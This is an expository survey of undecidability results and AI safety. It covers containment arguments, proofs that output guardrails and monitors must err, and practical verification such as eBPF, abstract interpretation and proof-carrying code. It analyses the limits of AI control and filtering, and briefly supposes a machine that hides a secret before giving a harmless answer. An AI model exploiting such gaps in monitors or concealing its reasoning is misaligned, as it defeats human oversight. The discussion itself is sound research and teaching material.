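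The proof uses Hilbert's tenth problem, which is to find an algorithm that decides whether a polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. In 1970, Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that no such algorithm exists. To turn an equation into an encoder, we let the number of a's in the text stand for x and the number of b's for y. The encoder has to multiply these numbers, which it can do by averaging twice.

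Take the equation x² − 2y² − 1 = 0 and the text aaabb, followed by an end marker, which makes six tokens.

1. The first attention layer gives every token the same weight. The averages are the proportions of the tokens: 3/6 for a, 2/6 for b and 1/6 for the end marker.
2. A ReLU network keeps the number 3/6 at each a and replaces it with 0 everywhere else. It computes ReLU(u − (1 − v)), where u is 3/6 and v is 1 at an a and 0 elsewhere.
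3. The second attention layer averages again. Three of the six tokens hold 3/6, so the average is 9/36, which is x² divided by 36. In the same way, it obtains 4/36 for y² and 1/36 for the constant 1.
4. The network adds up the terms: 9/36 − 8/36 − 1/36 = 0. So x = 3 and y = 2 solve the equation, and the encoder accepts.

The encoder accepts at least one text if and only if the equation has a solution. Equations of higher degree don't need more layers, because we can split them into quadratic ones by adding unknowns. For example, x³ = y + 1 becomes z = x² and zx = y + 1. The proof doesn't use the exponential function in softmax, because every token has the same weight in each layer. The problem was still open in September 2026 for softmax encoders with a single attention layer, according to *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026).

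The construction fails with fixed precision. In a common 16-bit format, the smallest positive number is about 6 × 10^−8, so the term for the constant 1 rounds to 0 once the text has more than about 6,000 tokens. The encoder can then no longer distinguish an exact solution from one that is slightly off.

Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues also tested whether training can produce this kind of counting. They trained small softmax encoders to decide whether the number of b's in a text was at most the k-th power of the number of a's, for k from 1 to 5. The encoders were right at least 99% of the time on texts of up to 500 letters, and at least 94% on texts of 501 to 1,000 letters. Training can therefore produce a good approximation of this counting, but the undecidability proof needs exact answers at every length, which these encoders didn't give.

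### Comparing two transformers

Unique-hard attention selects only one position at a time, and an encoder that uses it can't count as one that averages over positions can. It recognises only some of the regular languages, which are the simplest class in the Chomsky hierarchy. Satisfiability (whether such an encoder accepts any input) is therefore decidable, and so is equivalence (whether two such encoders accept the same inputs). But *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) proves that both problems are EXPSPACE-complete. For deterministic finite-state machines, which can recognise all of these languages, both can be solved in polynomial time.

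A small transformer can specify a much longer text. Bergsträßer and colleagues give the example of an encoder that accepts only texts whose entries are numbered in binary, from 0000 to 1111. At the end of each entry, the encoder uses attention to find the end of the previous entry and checks that the number has gone up by one. With four digits, any text it accepts must have 16 entries, and each further digit doubles the number of entries.

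An encoder can check a table with many rows by also comparing each entry with the previous entry that has the same number, and the rows can record the run of a Turing machine. Bergsträßer and colleagues use this method to build encoders whose size grows only polynomially with n, but that accept no text shorter than 2^(2^n) tokens. For n = 10, that is more than 10^308 tokens.

No test could find such a text, but no user could send one either. The problem is easier for an engineer who only needs a guarantee for messages of realistic length. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* considers transformers with two attention layers, finite arithmetic and a limit on the input's length. Deciding whether such a transformer never gives a certain output is co-NP-complete. An input that produces the output is a short proof that the answer is "no", but a "yes" may have no short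 proof.

The results for unique-hard attention also hold at fixed precision if the hardware always adds numbers in the same order. Bergsträßer and colleagues point out that rounding can otherwise change a sum. The results don't automatically carry over to real language models, because softmax transformers with fixed precision may be weaker than those with unique-hard attention. Bergsträßer and colleagues leave open how compactly softmax transformers can describe such long texts.

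In the table below, the questions about decoding loops concern one fixed model with varying input. In the questions about encoders, the encoder varies, and each question covers all inputs.

| Architecture | Precision | Question | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with extended decoding | fixed, with an unlimited string | Does the run stop on this input? | undecidable |
| Language model adding one token per step | fixed, with a string of any length | Does the run stop on this input? | decidable |
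| Encoder, average-hard attention, rich position information | exact, or growing with the logarithm of the length | Does it accept any input? | undecidable |
| The same encoder | exact | Does it accept any input up to a given length? | NP-complete (limit in unary) or NEXP-complete (in digits) |
| Encoder with freely chosen position information | fixed | Does it accept any input? | decidable, NEXP-hard |
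| Encoder, softmax, two layers, no position information | exact, or growing with the logarithm of the length | Does it accept any input? | undecidable |
| Encoder, unique-hard attention | exact or fixed | Does it accept any input? Do two encoders accept the same inputs? | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Transformer with two attention layers | finite | Does it avoid a given output on all inputs up to a given length? | co-NP-complete |

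## Arguments that AI safety cannot be verified

The results about neural networks each concern a particular kind of model and a particular question about it. Some researchers argue more broadly that nobody can verify the safety of an advanced AI system, whatever its design. The argument usually runs like this:

1. An advanced AI system is a program that can carry out any computation.
2. Whether it is safe depends on what it does, so safety is a behavioural property.
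3. Some programs are safe and others are not, so the property is non-trivial.
4. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial behavioural property.
5. Therefore nobody can verify that an advanced AI system is safe.

Rice's theorem is about methods that work for all programs, while the conclusion is about one system. The assumption that the system can carry out any computation is meant to justify applying the theorem to it. If an AI can run every program, verifying that the AI is safe seems to require verifying that every program is safe.

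### A program that does harm if another program halts

The first prominent version of the argument came from Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, although their 2016 preprint already contained the theorem. They consider a machine that runs a program R on an input D, the state of the world, and acts on the world according to the output. The machine is containable if some control strategy stops it whenever there is reason to predict that R will harm people on input D, and otherwise lets it act. Such a strategy needs a procedure that always finishes and correctly answers whether running R on D will do harm. A reduction from the halting problem rules this procedure out:

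1. Take any Turing machine T and any input I.
2. Write a program that runs T on I and then calls HarmHumans, a routine that harms people and takes a finite time.
3. Running T harms nobody, because a Turing machine has no contact with the outside world. The new program therefore does harm if and only if T halts on I.
4. A procedure that could predict harm for every program and input would therefore solve the halting problem.

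The theorem covers all programs and all inputs, and it rules out only a strategy that stops every harmful machine and no harmless ones. Never letting the machine act would prevent all the harm in this model, but it fails the definition because it also stops harmless machines. So the theorem is no evidence that a superintelligence would escape from a locked box. Alfonseca and colleagues object to locking one up for other reasons, mainly that people would lose the benefits of having it.

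"Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained" applies its theorem to a single superintelligent machine by assuming that the machine's program, R, can simulate a universal Turing machine, that its possible inputs include every program, and that its language contains HarmHumans. These assumptions are too weak to show that harm by that machine is undecidable. An AI could run any program it receives in a sealed part of its memory and turn on a green light if the program stops. It could carry out any computation, and no algorithm could predict the light for every program, but a brief inspection of its code might still establish that it never calls HarmHumans. As with Rule 110, universality makes some question about the system undecidable, but showing that the question is about harm takes a separate argument.

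*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* similarly argues from the theorems of Gödel and Turing that any sufficiently expressive AI will behave unpredictably. But a system that can run every program may still run only predictable ones.

In the 2021 version, Alfonseca and colleagues concede that their result rules out only a single algorithm that works in all cases, and that approximate methods might make the error rate as small as anyone likes, though not zero. They dismiss restricting the programs, because a superintelligence would be written in a Turing-complete language and would take in the state of the world. But nearly all software is written in such languages, including programs that people have proved correct. To illustrate the difficulty, they mention about 40 five-state Turing machines that nobody could then prove to run forever. The Busy Beaver collaboration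 has since settled all of them.

### Robots that never stop

Rice's theorem is about programs that take an input and may return an output. A robot's program runs indefinitely, must respond to its sensors in time, and usually can't be combined freely with another robot's program. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen therefore proved a separate theorem for robots in *Validating Non-trivial Semantic Properties of Autonomous Robots* (2022). In their model, a robot repeats a cycle of reading its sensors, computing for a bounded number of steps, and acting. A property, such as obeying the traffic rules, is a set of acceptable endless sequences of sensor readings and actions. A robot has the property if every sequence it can produce is in that set.

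The proof uses robots that can idle while computing internally. If idling forever is acceptable, we build a robot that idles while it simulates a Turing machine, a few steps per cycle, and starts to behave like a robot that violates the property if the machine halts. If idling forever violates the property, we take a robot that has the property and make it run the same simulation as it acts, then idle forever if the machine halts. Either way, the new robot has the property if and only if the machine never halts. So no algorithm can decide, for every robot program, whether the robot has the property, and no search can confirm every robot that has it.

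The theorem applies only to properties that meet two conditions. Idling first must not excuse a later violation, and if idling forever violates the property, acting for a while and then idling forever must violate it too. "Never drive through a red light" meets both conditions. "Deliver the parcel at least once" fails the second, because a robot that delivers the parcel and then idles forever has satisfied it. The theorem also requires the robots to have a universal processor or access to an outside computer that has one.

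Wiedermann and van Leeuwen also consider a tester who can read the robot's program, choose the situations it faces, and watch it for a limited time before giving a verdict. For each property of this kind, some robot proves the tester wrong by waiting for the verdict and then doing the opposite. This holds even if the tester can do things no algorithm can, but it depends on the robot learning the verdict.

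### Systems that rewrite themselves

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) tries to rule out every way around the argument. The main theorem is that no algorithm can certify the safety of a highly expressive AI infallibly, completely and tractably. The formal definitions require the algorithm to do this for an arbitrary program, so for unlimited inputs the theorem restates Rice's theorem.

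For finite machines, Gumbau Mezquita relies on Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 proof that no algorithm can list all the first-order sentences that hold in every finite structure. First-order sentences make statements about "every object" or "some object", and a finite structure is a finite collection of objects with relations between them. A first-order sentence can describe a computer's run, so no algorithm can decide for every safety requirement whether it holds on all finite hardware. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that checking one fixed finite configuration is decidable, although it is PSPACE-hard in the worst case.

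The most original part is about AI systems that modify themselves. An update rule is an algorithm that turns the program of one version into the program of the next. Gumbau Mezquita proves that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether an update leaves its safety status unchanged, as long as the rule and the definition of safety meet three conditions:

- The rule treats programs alike if they compute the same function.
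- A program that never answers counts as unsafe, and still does after an update.
- The rule makes at least one safe program unsafe.

The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of keeping the same status. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no algorithm can decide whether the next version of a system will be safe, even if we know the current one is, and that lasting safety can be certified only for systems that have stopped changing what they compute.

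A small example shows that neither conclusion follows. In it, a program counts as safe if it returns an answer on input 0. On every input, each new version runs the old version on 0. If the answer is even, the new version returns that answer plus 2, and if it is odd, the new version runs forever. This rule meets all three conditions. But if we know that the current version is safe, we can run it on 0, get its answer and tell whether the next version is safe. If it returns 0, the next versions return 2, 4, 6 and so on. All of them are safe, and no two compute the same function. The theorem is difficult to apply to a certified system because its proof relies on programs whose current safety is unknown.

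Gumbau Mezquita also argues that a second AI can't solve the problem by supervising the first, because a supervisor capable of auditing a general AI would be a general AI too, and would need its own supervisor. This assumes that checking work takes as much ability as doing it. But when a system supplies a proof of its safety, a fairly simple program can check the proof, however hard it was to find.

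### Rulebooks with checkable evidence

Suppose an AI assistant writes programs and a gatekeeper decides from the code whether each one may run. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, asks whether two finite rulebooks, one for programs to allow and one for programs to refuse, can classify every program correctly. The rules can be arbitrarily long and sophisticated, but each verdict needs a certificate that a program can verify in finite time.

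Pérez-Acle considers three requirements for programs: never to perform a forbidden operation, to publish the same report whatever the value of a secret bit, and to answer every request eventually. A rulebook for refusals can cover every program that performs the forbidden operation, because the number of steps before the operation occurs is a certificate. But no rulebook for permissions can cover every program that never performs it, since it would have to certify every machine that runs forever.

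For the other two requirements, neither rulebook can be complete. Two programs built around a Turing machine M illustrate this for the secret bit, if only the content of the report counts and not its timing:

- If the bit is 0, the program publishes a 7 at once. If the bit is 1, it publishes a 7 when M halts. The reports differ if and only if M never halts, so certificates for all leaks would include a certificate for every machine that runs forever.
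- If the bit is 0, the program publishes nothing. If the bit is 1, it publishes a 7 when M halts. The reports are the same if and only if M never halts, so certificates for all programs that keep the secret would have to do the same.

Pérez-Acle also shows how to construct a safe program that a given rulebook fails to approve. The construction starts with a rulebook for permissions that never approves a program which performs the forbidden operation. The new program contains this rulebook, searches for a certificate approving the program itself, and performs the operation if it finds one. If such a certificate existed, the rulebook would have approved a dangerous program. So no certificate exists, and the program searches forever without doing anything forbidden. It is safe but never approved, and it is only a fixed amount longer than the rulebook. Adding it to the rulebook creates a longer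 rulebook, which fails to approve another safe program.

The theorem covers every program in a Turing-complete language, with no limit on running time. If a requirement instead applies only to the first T steps, both rulebooks can be complete, but a checker that is always right must spend nearly T steps on some programs. Pérez-Acle states that the theorem does not imply that deployed AI agents fail, and gives no probability of harm. Simulations with 2.2 million random programs suggest that the obstacle comes from adversarial programs rather than typical ones.

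A gatekeeper also does not need to classify every program. A checkable list is enough if it includes every program the gatekeeper must admit and none it must refuse, and it may include or omit any others.

### Filtering what a language model writes

Many companies put a filter between a language model and its users. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) shows when such a filter can be perfect. It treats a policy as a set of forbidden texts, and the filter, or guard, as an algorithm that always finishes and either blocks or passes each text. If the model can produce every finite text, a guard that blocks exactly the forbidden texts exists if and only if the policy is decidable.

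An algorithm that decides the policy can serve as the guard, which proves one direction. For the other direction, suppose we have a perfect guard. To decide whether a text is forbidden, we search for a prompt and random choices that make the model produce it, then check the guard's verdict.

If the policy is undecidable, every guard is wrong about infinitely many texts. If a guard were wrong about only finitely many, adding those exceptions to it would produce a guard that decides the policy, which is impossible. For the same reason, a guard that blocks every forbidden text must also block infinitely many permitted ones.

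The result depends only on the policy, not on the model's abilities, because a program that types random letters can also produce every finite text. A ban on listed phrases is decidable, but a ban on false statements about arithmetic is undecidable, as is a ban on programs that would delete a file when run. If the length of the text is limited, only finitely many texts are possible, so a perfect guard exists, though it may be impractical to build.

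Even when a policy is decidable, there may be no general way to check whether a guard enforces it. Amer and colleagues prove that if a policy forbids infinitely many texts, no algorithm can decide for every guard, from its code, whether it blocks all of those texts.

The theorem is about the number of texts on which errors occur, and even infinitely many errors can be rare or occur only in texts that nobody will ever write. Amer and colleagues stress that they have no lower bound on the average error. They recommend that a ban on outputs with a certain meaning or effect specify a tolerated error rate for a stated kind of use and a stated adversary.

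A monitor watches a program while it runs and can stop it before each action. A perfect monitor exists if and only if the set of forbidden sequences of actions is decidable. For example, no algorithm can determine from the code of every program whether it will delete a file, but a monitor can stop any program that is about to delete one.

Wiedermann and van Leeuwen write that their theorems rule out "ethical governors", software that keeps a robot from acting unethically while it operates. But the theorems are about judging a robot's entire future, and a governor has to judge only the next action. A governor can perfectly enforce rules that name specific actions. The difficulty returns if the rule forbids any action that could ever lead to harm, because the governor would then have to predict the consequences.

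### Whether Rice's theorem covers safety

Rice's theorem applies only to properties of the function that a program computes. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, argues that intelligence, containment and morality depend on more than that. A chatbot that took a year over each reply would seem less intelligent than a fast one with the same answers. A self-driving bus that has one second to avoid a crash is not acting morally if it deliberates for an hour. A machine might write a secret into its memory, where an observer could read it, and then erase it before giving a harmless answer. Fox concludes that Rice's theorem doesn't settle whether these traits are decidable, and that the question stays open until somebody defines them precisely.

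This objection is valid against arguments that rest on Rice's theorem alone, but it gives little reason to expect a decision method. Fox proves that some traits the theorem doesn't cover are also undecidable, and suspects that containment is one of them. The reduction by Alfonseca and colleagues doesn't use Rice's theorem. Requiring programs to answer quickly doesn't help either. As in the proof about programs that halt on every input, we can write a program that runs a Turing machine M on a blank tape for n steps, where n is now the length of the program's input. The program outputs something harmful if M halts within those steps, and a harmless message otherwise.

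This program answers every input in time roughly proportional to the input's length, and it is safe on all inputs if and only if M never halts. So if "quick" allows more time for longer inputs, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it is both quick and safe. With a fixed limit, such as one second, a program can read only a limited amount of input, and the question becomes decidable.

### Building only machines that halt

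In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned, meaning that it does what its designers intend. They propose that, instead of arbitrary AIs, developers build systems from components with proven properties, combine them only in ways that preserve those properties, and make sure that every system halts. The proposal assumes that there is an algorithm, called a judge, that determines whether a given output is acceptable for a given input.

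According to Melo and colleagues, a guarantee of halting makes alignment and other properties decidable. This is true if inputs have a fixed size of L bits, because a checker can run the system on all 2^L of them, but it is false if inputs can be any length. For example, a program that takes a number n as input and runs a Turing machine M for n steps always halts, but no algorithm can decide for every M whether the program will ever output something harmful.

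A better part of the proposal avoids verifying the model. The system passes the model's output to the judge, and if the judge rejects it, the system returns a stock answer that the judge accepts. The judge therefore accepts every output the system returns, whatever the model does, provided that the model and the judge always halt and every input has an acceptable stock answer. The guarantee is only as good as the judge, and Melo and colleagues regard defining the judge as the main practical difficulty.

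They also point out that a model that always halts can become part of an agent that calls it endlessly. One of their remedies, a counter that forces the agent to stop, works. Another is a reward that shrinks over time until continuing brings a net loss. This doesn't guarantee a stop, because it works only if the agent actually pursues the reward, and Melo and colleagues themselves argue that nobody can verify this for arbitrary systems.

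Gumbau Mezquita objects that restricting AI to finite machines that halt makes only single configurations decidable, but a self-modifying system could move to any other. The objection matters for a system that can acquire more memory or rewrite itself without limit, but a developer who sells a fixed system for known hardware doesn't need a guarantee for all finite machines. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that halting makes the question of alignment decidable but doesn't make a system aligned.

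### One system or all systems

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge replied to Alfonseca and colleagues in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (February 2021), pointing out that developers study particular programs, not arbitrary ones. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Similarly, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is easy to predict, and researchers have proved that an entire operating system works as specified.

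This defeats the step from Rice's theorem to the conclusion that nobody can verify a given AI. CSER also answers the argument that a superintelligence could run any program as a subroutine by pointing out that its designers could build it not to. The problems that people want an AI to solve aren't arbitrary, so it doesn't need to run arbitrary programs. The green light example suggests that even this restriction is unnecessary, since an AI can run arbitrary programs safely if their results cannot cause harm.

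The reply has limits. Even for a single system, a family of questions can be undecidable if the inputs vary, as with the Llama model with extended decoding. A developer who wants to know exactly which prompts are safe may have the same problem. The reply also doesn't help a regulator or an app store that has to judge whatever programs people submit, some of them written to deceive the checker.

Even a single question about a single system, such as whether Antihydra halts, may have an answer that nobody can find. CSER says that writing a program that is unpredictable in principle takes deliberate effort, but producing one that nobody can predict in practice can take much less. CSER accepts that complex AI systems may be unpredictable in practice, and calls this a great potential source of risk.

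### What counts as harm

To prove anything about safety, researchers first have to replace it with something that mathematics can handle:

| Work | What represents unsafe behaviour |
|---|---|
| Alfonseca and colleagues | a call to a routine named HarmHumans |
| Wiedermann and van Leeuwen | an endless sequence of sensor readings and actions outside the acceptable set |
| Gumbau Mezquita | a function outside a given set |
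| Pérez-Acle | a forbidden operation, a report that depends on a secret, or a missing answer |
| Amer and colleagues | a text, or a sequence of actions, from a forbidden set |
| Melo and colleagues | an output that the judge rejects |

None of these defines harm. Fox quotes the philosopher Derek Leben, who asks whether insulting people, lying to them or trespassing on their property harms them, and how likely harm must be before it counts. Any action could lead to harm, so a machine without such a threshold could never act.

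Großmann (2026) argues in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* that nobody can test an AI for alignment in advance, because later events can make an action misaligned. People disagree about what an AI should do, and their values change over time, partly because of AI itself. The effects of an action can also depend on facts that nobody knows yet. In one example, an AI helps a drug company improve how a protein binds to its target, which seems harmless until a new pathogen emerges that relies on a closely related interaction. Großmann therefore recommends judging an AI by a target chosen beforehand, as negligence law judges people by what they could have known at the time.

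Großmann also claims that alignment is "not solvable" even for a precise target, but proves no new theorem. Großmann draws on existing results, including those on undecidability, the unreliability of filters and monitors, and training methods that optimise an imperfect substitute for the real goal. Großmann says that the computational results are about worst cases, and that developers can achieve narrow, well-specified goals under restricted conditions. The claim is therefore that nobody can guarantee alignment under all the conditions an AI may meet in open-ended use, which is much weaker than the title suggests.

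The vagueness of harm doesn't undermine the impossibility theorems, because Rice's theorem applies to any precise definition of harm that depends only on a program's behaviour and that some programs meet and others don't. But if harm depends on future events, analysing a program can't settle whether it is harmful, even when every question about its behaviour is decidable. This problem is separate from undecidability, since even a printed table that gives one fixed answer to each of ten questions could turn out to be harmful because of later events.

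The choice of definition can also make verification much easier. Nobody can check in general that a controller will never contribute to an injury, but it may be simple to prove that it never opens a valve while the pressure is above five bar. Amer and colleagues note that whether a policy can be enforced exactly depends on how it is specified. The valve proof fully establishes a narrower property, and whether that makes anyone safer depends on how well the rule was chosen.

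### How the press reported the theorem

News reports have often left out the difference between verifying all programs and verifying one. The Max Planck Society's 2021 press release about the paper by Alfonseca and colleagues stated fairly accurately in its text that no single algorithm can determine whether an AI would do harm. Its headline, "We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines", turned this result into a prediction about human control.

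In autumn 2026, the news outlet RBC-Ukraine claimed that fundamental mathematical limits make it impossible for AI to be completely predictable and safe. It attributed this to a study in *Transactions of the American Mathematical Society*, the journal in which Rice published his theorem in 1953. The article correctly describes the theorem as a limit on programs that check arbitrary code. It then concludes that nobody can guarantee the safe behaviour of an AI in all situations, but the theorem doesn't imply this for any particular AI. It also concludes that scientists have given up on proving safety and use only limited tests. This is wrong, since researchers still prove safety properties of particular programs and neural networks.

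The same article gives lack of time as another barrier. The 77 years it calculates for finding the shortest route through 20 cities is the time a computer would need to try every route, and better algorithms take seconds. Its AI safety example is a system with six safety parameters and ten settings for each, which makes a million combinations. At a million checks per second, a computer could test them all in one second.

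## Guarantees that remain possible

If a property is undecidable, no checker can be sound, complete and certain to finish for every program. Engineers who need a guarantee therefore settle for a weaker one. They may restrict the programs, accept the answer "unknown", leave finding a proof to someone else, judge a run only up to the present moment, or accept a small chance of error. Products in daily use rely on all of these approaches.

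### Languages in which every program ends

A programming language is total if every program in it ends on every input. The simplest way to achieve this is to allow only loops whose number of iterations is fixed before they start. Proof assistants such as Lean and Coq also allow a function to call itself, as long as some measure of its input gets smaller each time and can't keep shrinking forever. For example, Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of a and b replaces the pair with b and the remainder of a divided by b. The second number is a whole number that falls at every step, so the method must end. The Collatz rule is just as easy to write as a function, but a programmer who wants Lean to accept it as total would have to prove that every starting number reaches 1, which nobody has done.

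A total language, in which every program ends, always leaves out some programs that do end. One example is its own interpreter. We can list the language's programs that take and return a whole number as P1, P2, P3, and so on. The interpreter takes n and x and returns the output of Pn on x. It always ends, because every program in the list does. Let d be the program that takes n, runs the interpreter on (n, n) and adds 1. If the language could express its interpreter, it could also express d, so d would be in the list, say as Pk. But then the output of Pk on k would be 1 more than itself, which is impossible, so the language can't express its interpreter. Programmers get round this by giving the interpreter a limit on steps, after which it returns "out of time".

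Every program in a total language halts, but questions about its outputs can remain undecidable. Restrictions that also limit memory or input make more questions decidable. Similarly, the designer of a file format can make it regular, which allows a filter that always finishes, accepts every valid file and rejects all others.

### Programs that Linux checks before running

An operating system's kernel can access all of the computer's memory, so a faulty program inside it can crash the whole machine. Linux nevertheless lets users load small programs into its kernel, mostly to filter network traffic and measure performance. These programs use a restricted instruction set called eBPF, and the kernel checks each one with the eBPF verifier before accepting it.

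The verifier follows every path the program could take, one instruction at a time. It has no access to the input, so for each register it records the kind of value it holds and the smallest and largest number that value could be. Suppose a program reads a byte from a network packet and uses it to pick one of the 14 entries in a table, numbered 0 to 13.

1. After the program reads the byte, the verifier records the range 0 to 255.
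2. The program tests whether the number is greater than 13, which creates two paths.
3. On one path the range is 14 to 255, and the program ends there.
4. On the other path the range is 0 to 13. Every number in it is a valid entry, so the verifier accepts the lookup.

Without the test, the range at the lookup would still be 0 to 255, and the verifier would reject the program.

The verifier normally checks loops one iteration at a time, and it gives up after examining a million instructions. Twenty consecutive conditional branches create more than a million paths. To save work, the verifier drops a path when it reaches a point it has already checked for the same values or a wider range.

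Keeping a separate range for each register makes the verifier incomplete. Suppose x is between 0 and 10, and the program computes y = 10 − x. The sum x + y is always 10, but the recorded ranges for x and y are both 0 to 10, so the verifier calculates a range of 0 to 20 for the sum. It then rejects a lookup that uses the sum as an index into a table with 11 entries, although index 10 is within the table. The programmer has to add a test that can never fail. Compilers cause similar rejections when they rearrange a correct program so that the verifier no longer connects a test with the value it protects.

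An accepted program is certain to end, but it may take a long time. A function that Linux added in 2022 repeats a piece of code up to 8,388,608 times. Three nested loops of this length run about 6 × 10^20 rounds, which would take almost 19,000 years at a billion rounds per second.

The guarantee also depends on the verifier's code being correct. At a hacking contest in 2020, Manfred Paul exploited an error in how the verifier calculated ranges for 32-bit operations. The recorded range didn't include the register's actual value, so a program could pass the check and then read and write kernel memory it wasn't allowed to access. That gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. Partly because of such errors, many versions of Linux now let only administrators load eBPF programs by default.

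A verifier is a single fixed program, so researchers can try to verify it. *Verifying the Verifier* (Vishwanathan et al., 2023) translates the range calculations in the kernel's source code into logical formulas and uses a solver to search for cases in which a calculated range is too narrow. It examines 16 versions of the kernel, reports new errors in older ones, and proves that the range analysis in the latest of them is sound. The proof doesn't cover the rest of the verifier.

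### Analysis that may answer "unknown"

Tracking ranges is a form of abstract interpretation, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977. The analyser replaces exact values with easily described sets, each large enough to contain every value that could occur. If the final set contains no forbidden value, the program is safe. Otherwise the result is "unknown", because the program may be faulty or the set may be too large.

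This method can always finish, even on programs with unlimited loops. Suppose a counter starts at 0 and a loop adds 1 to it in each round. The range of possible values would keep growing, from 0–1 to 0–2 to 0–3 and so on, so after a few rounds the analyser widens it to "0 or more", which further rounds don't change. This loses the upper limit, but the result is true for every round.

Such an analysis can cover large programs. In 2003, a tool called Astrée proved that the 132,000 lines of C in the Airbus A340's main flight-control software contained no errors of certain kinds, such as dividing by zero or reading outside an array. It raised no false alarms, but its developers had adapted it to this type of software.

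The same arithmetic works for neural networks. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, uses the neuron ReLU(2x + 1) as a first example. If x can be any number from −1 to 1, we get:

| Quantity | Smallest value | Largest value |
|---|---|---|
| x | −1 | 1 |
| 2x | −2 | 2 |
| 2x + 1 | −1 | 3 |
| ReLU(2x + 1) | 0 | 3 |

This proves for infinitely many inputs at once that the neuron never outputs more than 3. The range is exact here, but it becomes too wide when the same input arrives by two routes, as with x and y in the eBPF example. Suppose the network's final output is ReLU(2x + 1) − 2x. Interval analysis subtracts the range of 2x, −2 to 2, from the range of the ReLU, 0 to 3, and gets −2 to 5. The output is actually always between 1 and 2, because it is 1 when the neuron is active and −2x when it isn't. Interval analysis therefore returns "unknown" when used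 to check whether the output always stays below 2.5, even though it does.

We can get a tighter bound by using straight lines as limits. If z = 2x + 1, then z is between −1 and 3. On this range, ReLU(z) is never above the line from 0 at z = −1 to 3 at z = 3, which is 3(z + 1)/4, or 1.5x + 1.5. Subtracting 2x leaves 1.5 − 0.5x, so the output is at most 2, and the answer is now "yes". The bound is tighter because x stays in the formula, so the two routes can partly cancel.

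In a larger network, the lines also lose accuracy from layer to layer. The checker can then treat inputs that make a certain neuron active separately from inputs that don't. In each case, that neuron is exactly linear. Splitting on enough neurons settles any such question about a ReLU network without feedback, but k neurons may require 2^k cases, so in practice "unknown" usually means that the checker ran out of time.

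### Programs that come with a proof

Finding a proof can be very hard, but checking one is mechanical. In 1996, George Necula and Peter Lee based proof-carrying code on this difference. Like the designers of eBPF, they wanted a kernel to safely run packet filters written by strangers.

1. The kernel's owner publishes a safety policy, for example that a filter may read only the packet and write only to its own small memory.
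2. The author of a filter sends the program together with a formal proof.
3. The kernel calculates from the program's code a logical statement that is true only if the program obeys the policy.
4. The kernel checks that the proof establishes exactly this statement, and if so runs the program at full speed.

Step 3 prevents an author from attaching a valid proof about some other program. The kernel's owner has to trust the program that calculates the statement and the one that checks the proof, both of which can be short, but not the author or the tool that found the proof.

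The method requires someone to supply the proof. In 2009, researchers completed a proof that seL4, an operating system kernel with about 8,700 lines of C, meets its specification. The proof had about 200,000 lines and took around 20 person-years. Automatic tools can handle simpler properties of larger programs, and they increasingly supply evidence that other programs can check. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (2026) describes the fifteenth Competition on Software Verification, which included both verifiers that produce such evidence and validators that check it.

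AI is making proofs easier to find. In *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (2025), Bursuc and colleagues gave language models formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs that a computer could check. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus, a tool for the programming language Rust, and 27% in Lean. Dafny and Verus leave much of the proof to an automatic solver, while Lean usually requires more of it from the model. On a different set of Dafny tasks, which provided the program and required only the proof, the success rate rose from 68% to 96% in about a year. Most of these programs were short, but models have since worked on far longer proofs, such as the Lean version of the proof of the fifth Busy Beaver value.

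Undecidability doesn't prevent further progress of this kind. If a proof exists in a given formal system, a search through all texts in order of length will eventually find it, so a better prover only has to find it sooner. Every sound automatic method fails to approve some correct program, but that program may be one nobody wants to use, and another method may approve it. Programmers usually have a reason to think their code works, and the proof spells out that reason. The main consequence of undecidability for a prover is that no computable limit on proof length applies to all programs, so a long unsuccessful search isn't enough to show that no proof exists.

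Nobody chose a trained neural network's weights for stated reasons, so a prover has to find a reason why the network has a given property, and there may not be a short one.

Even a correct proof establishes only what the specification requires. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification must also require that the output contain the same items as the input. Somebody has to notice such gaps, and an AI that writes both the program and the specification may leave them open. In *Verina*, a test by Ye and colleagues (2025), OpenAI's o4-mini wrote a specification that was neither too weak nor too strict in only about half of the tasks. Proof checkers can also be faulty, as the error in Lean's kernel in July 2026 showed.

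### Stopping a run at the first violation

A monitor can stop a program before any action, so it doesn't need to predict the rest of the run. Fred Schneider showed in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, a concept that goes back to Leslie Lamport. A rule is a safety property if every run that breaks it does so at some definite moment, after which nothing can repair the violation.

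One of Schneider's examples is that a program must not send messages after it has read a certain file. The monitor only has to remember whether the program has read the file. If it has, the monitor stops the program before it sends anything. Other rules are beyond its reach:

| Rule | Can a monitor enforce it by stopping the program? |
|---|---|
| Never send a message after reading the file | yes |
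| Answer every request eventually | no, because an answer could always still come |
| Answer every request within ten seconds | no, because stopping the program doesn't produce an answer |
| Publish the same report whatever the secret is | no, because this depends on what the program would have done with a different secret |

The third rule is a safety property because the ten seconds end at a definite moment. A monitor can detect a violation at that moment but cannot prevent it. Being a safety property is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a rule to be enforceable.

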